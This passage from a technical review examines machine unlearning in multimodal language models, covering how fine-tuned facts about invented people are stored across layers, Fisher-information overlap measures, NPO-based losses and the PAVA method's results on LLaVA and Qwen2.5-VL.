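However, parameter count may not be the right measure of what an adapter can learn. Each adapter can change its matrix in eight independent directions, whatever the matrix's size. By that measure, attention would have 32 directions per layer and the MLPs 24, or 43 per cent of the total, and a contribution of 60 per cent would show a real preference for MLPs. The 79 and 58 per cent figures don't show which reading is correct.

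The position of the adapters also affects how deeply a model learns facts. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught 25 invented facts to Llama-3.1-8B, with adapters in all 32 layers or in only eight early, middle or late layers. They tested the model with direct and reworded questions about the facts, and with questions that required it to generalise. With adapters in every layer, it answered 89.6 per cent of the direct and reworded questions correctly and 82.0 per cent of the generalisation questions. Late adapters did best among the restricted placements, with 52.1 and 63.1 per cent, while early adapters scored 32.4 and 20.4 per cent. The main patterns largely persisted when the researchers equalised the number of adapter parameters. Late adapters also generalised better than early ones in all five models they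 tested.

This result shows where a model can learn facts when training leaves it no other place. Panigrahi and colleagues' experiment with biases shows that this may differ from where the model puts them when it has a choice, so the result need not contradict the idea that facts belong in early-to-middle layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati also used written questions and didn't separate attention from MLPs. Their study does show that an experimenter can make late layers store facts just by putting the adapters there.

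If every layer of LLaVA had the same adapters, the number of adapters can't explain why the gain peaks in layers 8 to 15. This objection is therefore weaker against the peak than against the comparison between MLPs and attention, though the problem of order may still affect the peak.

Researchers could test the objection by fine-tuning LLaVA with adapters only on attention, only on MLPs, and on both, with the same total number of parameters each time. If attention-only adapters learned the 500 profiles just as well, the case for MLPs as the natural place for such facts would be weak. Repeating the transplant after full fine-tuning would also help by removing the limit on rank, although the MLPs would still have about twice as many weights to change.

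### Early storage and late recall

Ko and colleagues locate most of the MLP gain in layers 8 to 15 of 32, but Nief and colleagues got text models to recall facts using weights from the upper half alone. Both results can be true, because a model may store the same fact in two places. The middle MLPs could add Forsberg's city at the image tokens, as enrichment does at a written name, and the upper layers could retrieve it again at the last token. Either route was sometimes enough in Nief and colleagues' experiments, as one would expect if the model had two copies.

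The KAIST measurements could easily miss the second copy. They add layers from the bottom, so a fact stored in both places would appear to be stored only in the middle MLPs. They could also miss it because late recall in the text models depended on $O$ and the final MLPs together. In LLaVA, an MLP transplant would leave $O$ at its base weights, so the final MLPs might never receive the signal that triggers recall. An attention transplant would include $O$ but not those MLPs.

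The two studies also differ in ways that might make LLaVA rely less on late recall. Its fine-tuning paired facts with photographs, which may have linked image tokens directly to answers, and used LoRA, which could change each matrix only slightly compared with full fine-tuning. But LLaVA's language model, Vicuna, belongs to the Llama family, and late recall was strong in Llama 3.

Copying $O$ and the MLPs of layers 16 to 31 into the base model would be a direct test. If the upper layers strongly promote "Oslo" by themselves, resetting layers 8 to 15 would leave a usable copy of Forsberg's address above them. Dynamic grafting could then show at which tokens the middle layers matter. One run would use the profile-tuned MLPs in layers 8 to 15 only while the model processes the image tokens, and another would use them only at the last token. Based on causal tracing, the first run should recover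 much more of the answer.

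## Can identity be edited without harming vision?

The weight transplant showed that LLaVA's MLP layers store part of what the model learned about Lena Forsberg during fine-tuning. But those layers also process everything else in her photograph, so an edit that removes her address might leave the model unable to name the colour of her hair. Ko and colleagues estimated this risk before choosing which weights to change, using Fisher overlap, a measure calculated from Fisher information.

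### How much each weight matters

Suppose that raising one weight by 0.001 raises the score $S$ of Forsberg's city by 0.002. The gradient of $S$ with respect to that weight is 2. If the same change lowers the score of her occupation by 0.001, the gradient for that question is −1. Averaging gradients can be misleading, since values of 1 and −1 would average to zero, as if the weight affected neither answer. Fisher information avoids this by squaring each gradient before averaging:

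$$F_j = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the $j$-th weight, and the average is over a set of questions $q$. For the two questions about Forsberg, the average is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5. A high value means that a small change to the weight would noticeably improve or worsen the scores.

The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. A model with seven billion weights would need about 49 quintillion entries, so researchers usually keep only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight. The diagonal leaves out interactions between weights. If raising one weight cancels the effect of raising another, both can have high diagonal entries even though raising them together would change nothing.

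There are several ways to compute the diagonal, and van de Ven (2025) found in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that the choice can matter. The exact version averages over every answer the model could give, weighted by probability. The empirical version uses only the answer supplied with each question, as Ko and colleagues' formula does. Van de Ven used each to protect old skills while a network learned to classify new kinds of picture. Final accuracy was 84.9 per cent with the exact version, 83.3 per cent with the empirical version and 69.5 per cent with no protection.

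Fisher values also depend on the model's confidence. If the model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.99, $S$ is close to its maximum and the gradient is usually small. The facts to which a model assigns the highest probability may therefore contribute least to its Fisher values.

### From protecting skills to erasing facts

Researchers first used Fisher information in this way to prevent forgetting. A network that learns a new task tends to overwrite weights that an older task needs. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

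$$L = L_{\mathrm{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_j^{*}$ is the weight's value after the old task, $F_j$ is its Fisher information on that task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and it grows fastest for the weights that matter most to the old task. An agent that practised ten Atari games in turn learned to play several of them with this method, but never more than one with ordinary training.

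Kirkpatrick and colleagues also measured whether two tasks use the same weights. They scaled each task's Fisher values to add up to one and calculated an overlap, which for diagonal matrices is

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_j \sqrt{\hat F_{1,j}\,\hat F_{2,j}}$$

The overlap measure is 0 if the tasks share no weights and 1 if their scaled values are identical. It was tested on networks trained to read handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in different ways. When only a small square in the middle was shuffled, the tasks overlapped throughout the network. When nearly the whole image was shuffled, the overlap fell in the early layers but stayed high near the output, because both tasks still required choosing among the same ten digits.

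Unlearning targets weights that matter to the unwanted data but not to the rest. The method in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023) shrinks these weights towards zero. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) explains that the method was inspired by elastic weight consolidation and selects a weight when the ratio of its Fisher value on the forget set to its value on the retain set exceeds a threshold.

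Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUnlearner*, applied a similar ratio to multimodal models. They wanted a model to stop answering questions about a person's photograph but still answer when given the name. Their forgetting step changes a weight only if its Fisher value for the target image questions is at least as high as its Fisher value for the material to keep. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered accuracy on image questions about the forget set from 45.8 to 31.2 per cent, while accuracy on the retain set fell by only one point. The method could select weights anywhere in the model, but those that changed most were concentrated in the middle MLP and attention layers. This partly matches Ko and colleagues' choice of layers.

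*Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces MIP-Editor, which selects neurons instead of weights. To score neurons in the visual layers, it raises their activations in steps, as Dai and colleagues did to find knowledge neurons, but sums the squared gradients, a quantity closely related to Fisher information. For the text layers, it uses plain gradients. It then sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero and retrains only those.

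In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on image questions fell from 39.2 to 4.8 per cent for the forget set and rose from 37.7 to 58.2 per cent for the retain set. A rise that large must come from retraining on the retain set, so it is little help in judging how much damage the selection avoided. When the researchers instead chose neurons by a simpler score based on activations, accuracy fell to about 2 per cent on both sets. The choice of neurons clearly mattered, although this comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the squared gradients.

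### The KAIST comparison

For each person in the forget set, Ko and colleagues calculated every weight's Fisher value twice with the same photograph, once for identity questions, which require a stored fact, and once for visual questions. For a part of the model $M$, the Fisher overlap is the cosine between the two lists of values:

$$\rho(M) = \frac{\sum_{j \in M} F_j^{\mathrm{identity}}\,F_j^{\mathrm{visual}}}{\sqrt{\sum_{j \in M}\big(F_j^{\mathrm{identity}}\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{j \in M}\big(F_j^{\mathrm{visual}}\big)^2}}$$

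Fisher values are never negative, so the cosine lies between 0 and 1. For example, a part with four weights might have values of (4, 1, 0, 0) for identity and (0, 1, 3, 0) for vision. Only the second weight matters to both. The sum of products is 1 and the lengths of the two lists are √17 and √10, so the cosine is about 0.08. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' formula gives 0.22 for the same values, so figures from the two studies can't be compared directly.

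The overlap was highest in the vision encoder and the projector, lower in the decoder's attention, and lowest in its MLPs. The order was the same in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ko and colleagues conclude that the decoder's MLPs are the safest of these parts to edit.

The high overlap in the vision encoder may be due in large part to LLaVA's design, in which the encoder never receives the question. Its activations for Forsberg's photograph are therefore identical whether the user asks about her city or her hair. The gradient for a weight combines the activation that enters it with a signal passed back from the answer, and in the encoder and projector only that signal can differ between the two questions. In the decoder, the question and answer tokens also differ. Overlap should therefore be higher in the encoder and projector than in the decoder for any two questions about the same picture.

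This doesn't explain why identity and visual questions overlap less in MLPs than in attention. MLP entries may switch on only for particular patterns, so any two questions would tend to use different entries. A simple control would be to compare two kinds of visual question, such as those about hair colour and those about background. If the overlap in MLPs were just as low for that pair, the cause would be a general property of MLPs rather than a special separation between identity and vision. Even then, MLPs might still be the safest place to edit.

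### Shared weights, opposite effects

The sign of each gradient determines whether a change helps or harms, and squaring removes it. Suppose two weights have gradients of (1, 1) for Forsberg's city and (1, −1) for her hair colour. The squares are (1, 1) in both cases, so the Fisher overlap is 1, its maximum. But lowering both weights by 0.1 reduces the score for the city by 0.2 and leaves the score for hair colour unchanged, because the two effects on it cancel.

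A low Fisher overlap also doesn't show whether an edit will raise or lower the other score. In the four-weight example, suppose the gradients are (2, 1, 0, 0) for the city and (0, 1, 1.73, 0) for hair colour. Moving the weights by −0.1 times the city's gradient lowers the city score by 0.5 and the hair colour score by 0.1. If the second weight's gradient for hair colour were −1 instead of 1, the same move would raise the hair colour score by 0.1, but the Fisher overlap would still be 0.08.

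Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, give a formula that keeps the signs. When the forget set is much smaller than the retain set, removing its influence changes the loss $\ell$ on a retained example by approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx \rho\,\nabla \ell^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L_f$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is the size of the forget set divided by the size of the retain set, $\nabla L_f$ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss on the retain set. A positive result means harm and a negative one means improvement. The formula describes a model retrained without the forgotten data. Unlearning methods try to imitate that model, so a particular method may do more or less damage than the formula gives.

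Two other studies of unlearning kept the signs of the gradients, which squaring removes. *Confess What You Know* (2026) split the damage to retained knowledge into products of gradients and found that most of it came from requests to forget data the model had never learned. *AIM* (2026), from the same KAIST group, compared gradients in LLaVA's vision encoder for people to forget and people to keep, and found that the two sets of gradients pointed partly in opposite directions in the late layers.

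Squared gradients are still useful for estimating damage. Near a minimum of the loss, the gradients for different examples largely cancel, so the increase in loss from a change depends mainly on curvature. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that Fisher information is equivalent to this curvature near a minimum. Under the diagonal approximation, changing weight $j$ by $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}F_j\delta^2$.

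Fisher values also give a way to edit weights that both identity and visual questions use. Suppose that lowering either of two weights by 1 lowers the score for Forsberg's city by 1, but the first weight has a Fisher value of 10 for vision and the second has a value of 1. Lowering both by 0.5 reduces the city's score by 1 and raises the vision loss by about 1.38. Lowering the first by 0.09 and the second by 0.91 reduces the city's score by the same amount but raises the vision loss by only about 0.45. Huang and colleagues prove that dividing the forgetting gradient by the curvature, which the Fisher values estimate, does the least damage for a fixed amount of forgetting, as long as the curvature describes the loss well.

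The Fisher overlap for those two weights is 0.77, so a high overlap doesn't rule out a careful edit. *AIM* edits only the vision encoder. Judging by Ko and colleagues' comparison, this is the kind of part to avoid editing, but *AIM* uses Fisher information to limit the damage.

### What the cosine leaves out

A few large entries can dominate the cosine. For example, one weight might have a Fisher value of 100 for identity and 0 for vision, another the reverse, and 1,000 more a value of 1 for both. The shared weights would account for 91 per cent of the total for each kind of question, but the cosine would be only 0.09, because multiplying entries together gives the two large ones far more influence. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' measure would be 0.91. If facts about people rely on a few highly sensitive weights and many shared ones, Ko and colleagues' measure could barely reflect the shared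 ones.

The cosine also doesn't depend on the size of the values. Multiplying every visual Fisher value in the MLPs by 100 would leave the cosine unchanged, but the same edit would do about 100 times as much damage to vision. Comparing the total sensitivity of MLPs and attention would help show whether MLPs can tolerate as large a change.

Fisher values describe the model only at its current weights. An MLP entry whose gate is firmly closed contributes almost nothing and has a Fisher value near zero, because a tiny change won't open the gate, though a larger one might. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested Fisher values by adding noise to the weights of an agent that played the Atari game Breakout. The agent performed better when the noise avoided weights with high Fisher values than when it affected all weights equally, so the values were informative. But noise confined to changes that should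 have had no effect, according to the Fisher values, did as much harm as noise that merely favoured less important weights. The researchers concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

In *AIM*, the Fisher values shifted noticeably during unlearning. Their cosine similarity before and after was 0.67 to 0.79 for people to keep and 0.61 to 0.66 for people to forget. A map of them made at the start was still useful at the end, but no longer accurate. These figures are for the vision encoder, and the values in the MLPs might shift by a different amount.

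Finally, the overlap concerns only vision. It compares Forsberg's address with the colour of her hair, but not with Marco Silva's address, which may use many of the same MLP weights. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) proposes a check that could cover effects on other people's facts. After unlearning, it measures changes in Fisher information for the forgotten concept, closely related knowledge and unrelated knowledge. For Forsberg, the related knowledge could be facts about other scientists from Stockholm.

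### Does sharing lead to damage?

Even a perfect measure of sharing would be useful only if sharing leads to damage. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether it does by training six 254-million-parameter text models that differed in how far they separated biology from other subjects. All six were trained on the same English Wikipedia articles, of which biology made up about 3.7 per cent.

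To separate the subjects, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. Biology articles could update only these reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off, so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. One model never had this treatment, and the others had it for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training. Three measures of the models' final-layer activations confirmed that the treatment moved biology further from the other subjects.

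Wybitul and colleagues then made each model unlearn biology in three ways, with five random seeds per setting, and compared the damage once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4:

| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage to other subjects in the most separated models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Trains against biology text and for other text | About 4 times lower than without separation |
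| Weight divergence regularisation | Trains on other text while pushing weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times lower |
| Representation misdirection | Pushes activations for biology text in random directions | About 4 times lower |

This is good evidence that separation makes unlearning less harmful, because all six models had the same training articles and unlearning methods. The 1.3-fold difference is weak evidence, since the error ranges overlap. With representation misdirection, the model treated for 20 per cent of training did about as well as the most separated ones, so the trend wasn't perfectly regular. None of the methods tried to protect related fields such as medicine and chemistry. In these fields, separation again reduced the damage about fourfold with gradient ascent, but the damage followed no clear pattern with representation misdirection.

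The choice of unlearning method made a much larger difference than separation did with any method. Representation misdirection caused about a hundredth of the damage that weight divergence regularisation did. Low overlap may therefore help Ko and colleagues less than a good training objective. Their method, PAVA, also trains the model to keep its earlier answers about visible features, so it doesn't rely on low overlap alone.

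The experiment can't directly confirm the KAIST ordering. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement, and it also concentrated biology in a few parameters. They measured separation in activations, whereas Fisher overlap concerns weights. They also compared whole models, while Ko and colleagues compared parts of one model.

Fine-tuning on one task can also improve another that shares its important components. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one task tends to harm another more when the two share more of these components, but that the effect was positive when the tasks were similar. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on Yelp reviews improved its performance on film reviews by 47 per cent, with an overlap of about 45 per cent. Overlap shows that two tasks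 can affect each other, but whether the effect is helpful or harmful depends on what the model is trained to do.

Huo and colleagues made a comparison closer to the KAIST one. They ran MMUnlearner on different parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured accuracy on image questions:

| Part edited | Forget set | Retain set | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 45.2% | 47.4% |
| Decoder and projector | 30.4% | 43.2% | 46.5% |
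| Vision encoder | 33.6% | 42.4% | 38.3% |
| All | 31.2% | 44.2% | 46.7% |

Editing only the vision encoder removed slightly less about the forget set and did far more damage to answers about celebrities. This fits the KAIST ordering. But editing every part, including the encoder, did almost no damage to those answers, so editing the encoder isn't always harmful. Huo and colleagues suggest that the damage arose because they had no examples of real people when choosing which encoder weights to protect. The decoder was also edited together with the projector, another part with high overlap, and the test doesn't separate MLPs from attention.

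### Which MLP layers?

The overlap result compares the decoder's MLPs as a family with the other families. It supports editing MLPs but, unlike causal tracing and the weight transplant, doesn't single out any layers, so it gives no reason to prefer layer 10 to layer 25. Measuring the Fisher overlap for each MLP layer would show whether the layers that store identity also overlap least with vision.

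The choice of MLP layers matters a great deal. The profile-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 83.4 per cent of image questions about the retain set correctly. After unlearning in the MLP layers that ranked highest in causal tracing, without the extra training on visible features, it still answered 76.8 per cent correctly. After unlearning in the same number of randomly chosen MLP layers, it answered only 0.7 per cent correctly.

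## Does editing the located layers work better than editing others?

Ko and colleagues tested their choice of layers by applying unlearning to those layers. Their method, PAVA (pathway-aware visual-attribute anchoring), needs only photographs of the people to be forgotten and questions about them. Most unlearning methods for multimodal models also train on a retain set, but Ko and colleagues argue that such data is rarely available once a model is in use, and that rebuilding it would expose other people's details again.

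### How PAVA trains the model

PAVA trains only the MLP layers that ranked highest when Ko and colleagues traced photographs, up to a quarter of the decoder's layers. It trains eight layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and seven of 28 (layers 7 to 13) in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The choice of layers depends little on whose photographs the researchers trace. In Qwen, tracing photographs of three other groups of 25 people gave the same seven layers, and a fourth group's photographs gave a set that differed by one layer.

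The simplest way to make a model forget an answer is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse and lowers the answer's log-probability at every step. It has no natural stopping point. It pushes just as hard after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the model soon produces gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss that weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. PAVA uses this loss, known as NPO. For the answer $a$ to a question about a photograph, it is

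$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big], \qquad r = \frac{p_{\theta}(a)}{p_{\mathrm{tuned}}(a)}$$

Here $p_{\theta}(a)$ is the answer's probability in the model under training, $p_{\mathrm{tuned}}(a)$ is its probability in the profile-tuned model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as $r$ falls towards zero. Its gradient is the gradient that gradient ascent would use, multiplied by

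$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so $r$ and $w$ are both 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the answer is "Oslo, Norway", to which the profile-tuned model gave a probability of 0.36. When training has lowered this probability to 0.036, $w$ is 0.18. When the probability reaches 0.0036, $w$ is 0.02 and training on that answer has almost stopped. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, $w$ would still be 0.77 at that point. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

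NPO delays the damage but may not prevent it. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number under NPO. With language models, they got their best results by adding a loss on a retain set, which helped more when the model had to forget a larger share of its training data.

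PAVA has no retain set, so it uses a visual anchor instead. Before unlearning, the profile-tuned model answers questions about what is visible in the same photographs, such as hair, clothing and background. PAVA then trains the model to keep giving these answers, $v$, while it forgets the others:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{NPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta}(v)\big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls the strength of the anchor, and Ko and colleagues set it to 3. Lena Forsberg's photograph provides one answer to suppress, her city, and one to preserve, the colour of her hair.

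### Correctness and Relevance

GPT-4o-mini judges each answer for correctness and relevance. Correctness is the share of answers that contain any specific fact from the right answer. Relevance is the share that are of the right type, such as a place for a "where" question. If the model places Forsberg in Lima, Peru, its answer is relevant but not correct. "Bergen, Norway" would count as correct because the country matches, while "She is a marine biologist" would be neither correct nor relevant.

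Successful unlearning should give low Correctness and high Relevance on the forget set, and high Correctness on the retain set. Relevance helps identify a model that scores low on Correctness only because it no longer answers sensibly, but a confident false answer to a forget-set question still gets the ideal scores of low Correctness and high Relevance.

However, the right target for Correctness is above zero. Any overlap counts, so a model that had never seen Forsberg's profile would sometimes score by guessing a country or an occupation from her photograph. Ko and colleagues give no score for such a model, which makes it unclear how much of any remaining Correctness comes from knowledge rather than guesswork.

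### The same forgetting in different layers

To compare layers, Ko and colleagues used NPO alone to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B forget 5 per cent of the invented people, and varied only which weights they trained. The three ranked sets and the random set contain equal numbers of MLP layers. The attention row covers the layers around the peak that causal tracing found at the last token. The last row adds the visual anchor.

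| Weights trained | Forget Correctness | 95% interval | Retain Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (profile-tuned model) | 84 | 71–92 | 83.4 |
| Top-ranked MLPs | 50 | 37–63 | 76.8 |
| Middle-ranked MLPs | 66 | 52–78 | 72.3 |
| Bottom-ranked MLPs | 16 | 8–29 | 17.2 |
| Random MLPs | 0.7 | | 0.7 |
| Attention | 74 | 60–84 | 76.5 |
| Whole decoder | 60 | 46–72 | 73.5 |
| Top-ranked MLPs, with anchor | 36 | 24–50 | 74.9 |

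Editing the bottom-ranked or random layers also made the model lose the facts about everyone else, so the low forget scores for those layers are not successes. Among the runs without the anchor, only editing the top-ranked MLPs lowered scores a lot on the forget set and a little on the retain set.

The intervals are not Ko and colleagues' own, but follow from the number of questions. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues has two open-ended image questions per person, which makes 50 for the 25 people to forget. This explains why the forget scores move in steps of 2. The standard error of a share $p$ measured on $n$ questions is

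$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 25 correct answers out of 50, the standard error is 7 points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual intervals based on this formula are too narrow for small tests. The table uses Wilson's formula, one of the formulas they recommend. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because if the model tends to get both questions about a person right or both wrong, there are effectively fewer than 50 independent answers. In the extreme case there are 25, and the standard error rises to 10 points.

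Training the top-ranked MLPs showed its clearest advantage over training attention. It lowered forget Correctness by 24 points more, about 2.5 standard errors of the difference, while retain Correctness was almost the same. Training the middle-ranked MLPs did worse than training the top-ranked ones, by 16 points in forgetting (1.6 standard errors) and 4.5 points in retention (about 2.2 standard errors, if Ko and colleagues asked all 950 retain questions). Training the top-ranked MLPs also lowered forget Correctness by 10 points more than training the whole decoder, but that is about one standard error and could be chance. Every model answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably give tighter estimates.

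Other work on text models has found similar results. *KUDA* (2026) reports that unlearning in layers with a large traced MLP effect balanced forgetting and general ability much better than unlearning in layers with a large attention effect. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) found that changing attention's query and key matrices caused a lot of damage and little forgetting, while the gate matrices of MLPs were among the best targets. But the attention run in Qwen trained fewer parameters, which may explain some of its weak forgetting. At rank 8, the adapters on one of Qwen's MLP layers have 540,672 parameters, while those on one attention layer have 180,224, even if they cover all four attention matrices.

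### One run per row

The intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs, and Ko and colleagues ran everything once, with one random seed. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* measured this kind of variation by training image classifiers with 75 different seeds and unlearning from each of them. For one method, accuracy on the forgotten images had an average variance of 455, or a standard deviation of about 21 points. For some other methods, it hardly varied. Repeating the unlearning from the same trained model can't average out this variation, because it comes from the training.

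Differences between NPO-type methods can also be very stable. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) added a loss to SimNPO, a variant of NPO, and repeated the comparison with three seeds. The gain was about 30 times the standard deviation between seeds. Nobody has measured which case PAVA resembles. Repeating the unlearning runs on each of a few more fine-tuned copies of Qwen would settle it.

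### Why do random layers ruin the model?

The random row is the hardest result to explain, although it looks like the strongest evidence for the located layers. A random set should contain a mixture of high-, middle- and low-ranked layers, yet it did worse than any of the three ranked sets. It also did far worse than training the whole decoder, which includes every layer a random set could contain, so training those layers doesn't always ruin the model.

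Layers 0 and 1 are one possible explanation. Ko and colleagues exclude them from the top-ranked set but don't say whether they excluded them from the random and bottom-ranked sets. All later layers depend on their output, so a bad edit to either could spoil any answer. Seven layers drawn at random from all 28 have a 44 per cent chance of including at least one of the two.

The score of 0.7 per cent suggests more than one random draw, because a single model can't score 0.7 per cent on 50 questions. One correct answer out of 150, over three random sets of layers, would round to 0.7 per cent. If so, editing any of the three sets ruined the model, and the chance that all three included layer 0 or 1 is only about 9 per cent. These two layers are therefore unlikely to fully explain the damage, though excluding them from the random draws would be an easy check.

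The spacing of the layers is another possible explanation. The top-ranked layers in Qwen are consecutive, while a random set almost never is. *KUDA* found that some scattered sets produced slightly more forgetting but often reduced the model's general ability. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) trained different groups of layers in Llama-3.1-8B to make it less toxic, and groups of the same size gave widely different results. This suggests that the effects of single layers don't simply add up. However, LLaVA kept most of its knowledge even though the eight layers that PAVA trains in it are not all consecutive.

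A more specific explanation for the bottom-ranked layers is that most of them may be near the top of the decoder, where training could damage answers of every kind. The ranking measures what an MLP contributes at the image tokens, but the MLP's adapters change its output at every token. An MLP near the top may have no effect at the image tokens, because later layers no longer read them, and still strongly influence the next word at the last token. *TULIP* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that NPO did less harm to text models when it acted at a layer chosen separately for each input, and it attributes the improvement to sparing the readout layers, where the model turns its internal state into words.

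The learning rate could matter more than any of this, but Ko and colleagues don't report it for any of the runs. If they used the same rate throughout, it may have suited the top-ranked layers and been too high for the random ones. Their own group's results show how sensitive NPO is to training settings. In *AIM*, using NPO to make LLaVA forget 10 per cent of the people brought its scores down to zero on both the forget and the retain set. In the PAVA study, with the same model, benchmark and percentage, NPO left retain Correctness at 46.7. *AIM* also describes NPO as collapsing with longer training.

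The layers themselves could have caused the collapse through NPO's changing weight, $w$. If editing a set of layers can't make Forsberg's city less likely without affecting other answers, $w$ stays near 1 and training continues at full strength until the model breaks. But editing the attention and middle-ranked layers also produced little forgetting, and it didn't break the model.

Comparing whole training runs, rather than their endpoints, would separate these explanations. Ko and colleagues did this for complete methods by plotting how much the model retained at each level of forgetting, and they warn that a ranking based on one stopping point can flip. The same curves for random layers, at several learning rates, would show whether forget Correctness passes through 50 while retain Correctness is still above 70. If it does, the random row mostly reflects training for too long. If it doesn't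 at any learning rate, those layers are poor targets.

The comparison shows that the choice of layers matters under this training recipe, and that training the top-ranked MLPs makes the model forget more than training attention layers does, with about the same side effects. But it doesn't show that causal tracing is needed to find those MLPs, because the rule "train the MLPs in the second quarter of the decoder" picks nearly the same ones. In Qwen, the rule picks layers 7 to 13, exactly the layers that tracing selected, and in LLaVA it picks layers 8 to 15, which include six of the eight that tracing selected. Blocks of seven consecutive layers at other depths would be a better control than random sets, because they would show how much the exact depth matters.

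### More layers, and the anchor

Ko and colleagues also varied the number of top-ranked layers in Qwen, with the anchor in place:

| MLP layers trained | Forget Correctness | Retain Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62 | 81.8 |
| 5 | 50 | 77.9 |
| 7 | 36 | 74.9 |
| 9 | 36 | 72.3 |
| 14 | 44 | 73.6 |

Up to seven layers, each added layer increases forgetting but reduces retention somewhat. The 8-point difference between 7 and 14 layers is within the margin of error. A set of 14 must include several middle-ranked layers, which did worse when Ko and colleagues trained them as a set without an anchor. This suggests that PAVA doesn't need a very exact choice of layers when it uses the anchor.

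Ko and colleagues tested the top-ranked layers with and without the anchor but the whole decoder only without it, so their results don't show how much the choice of layers matters when the anchor is used. In the top-ranked layers, the anchor lowered forget Correctness from 50 to 36 and reduced retention by only 1.9 points. It might do as much for the whole decoder, in which case restricting the edit to the top-ranked layers would add little.

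The loss deepens forgetting even though it is meant to preserve answers. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect with their retain loss, up to a point. They suggest that it keeps the form of the answers intact, so NPO has to act on the facts. Strengthening the anchor eventually reduces forgetting. With $\lambda$ at 5, forget Correctness rises to 44 and retain Correctness to 78.4.

The anchor also helps protect vision, as intended. On LLaVA, Ko and colleagues trained the same layers with and without it and compared the two models at equal levels of forgetting. When the models had forgotten little, they answered new questions about visible features similarly well. As they forgot more, the model with the anchor scored up to 7 points higher, so restricting the layers was not enough by itself to protect vision.

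### The full method on two models

The next table gives forget and retain Correctness for complete methods. Gradient ascent and NPO train the whole decoder on the forget set alone. Gradient difference also trains the whole decoder, but it uses the retain set, which PAVA does not.

| Method | LLaVA, 5% | LLaVA, 10% | Qwen, 5% | Qwen, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 / 71.1 | 75 / 70.2 | 84 / 83.4 | 89 / 82.9 |
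| Gradient ascent | 36 / 51.8 | 30 / 27.7 | 40 / 61.2 | 54 / 55.0 |
| NPO | 54 / 61.2 | 48 / 46.7 | 60 / 73.5 | 68 / 64.2 |
| PAVA | 46 / 63.5 | 58 / 60.9 | 36 / 74.9 | 73 / 78.4 |
| Gradient difference | 44 / 66.5 | 54 / 75.4 | 54 / 87.9 | 66 / 87.1 |

PAVA does best on Qwen at 5 per cent. Its forget Correctness is 24 points below NPO's, and the gap is similar on a fill-in-the-blank test that GPT-4o-mini doesn't judge, with 34 per cent for PAVA and 60 for NPO. PAVA's forgetting also lasted better. When Ko and colleagues retrained the unlearned models on some of the forgotten people, Correctness for the others rose by an average of 2.3 points after PAVA and 8.7 after NPO.

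The advantage is much smaller on LLaVA, the model with the most detailed evidence about location. At 5 per cent, PAVA beats NPO by 8 points in forgetting and 2.3 in retention, but both differences are about one standard error or less. NPO scores slightly higher on the fill-in-the-blank questions about the retain set, 66.1 per cent against 63.7. PAVA has a higher Relevance on the forget set, 86 against 76, but that difference is also based on 50 answers. Gradient difference does slightly better than PAVA on both Correctness scores, so someone with a retain set could do about as well on LLaVA without locating anything.

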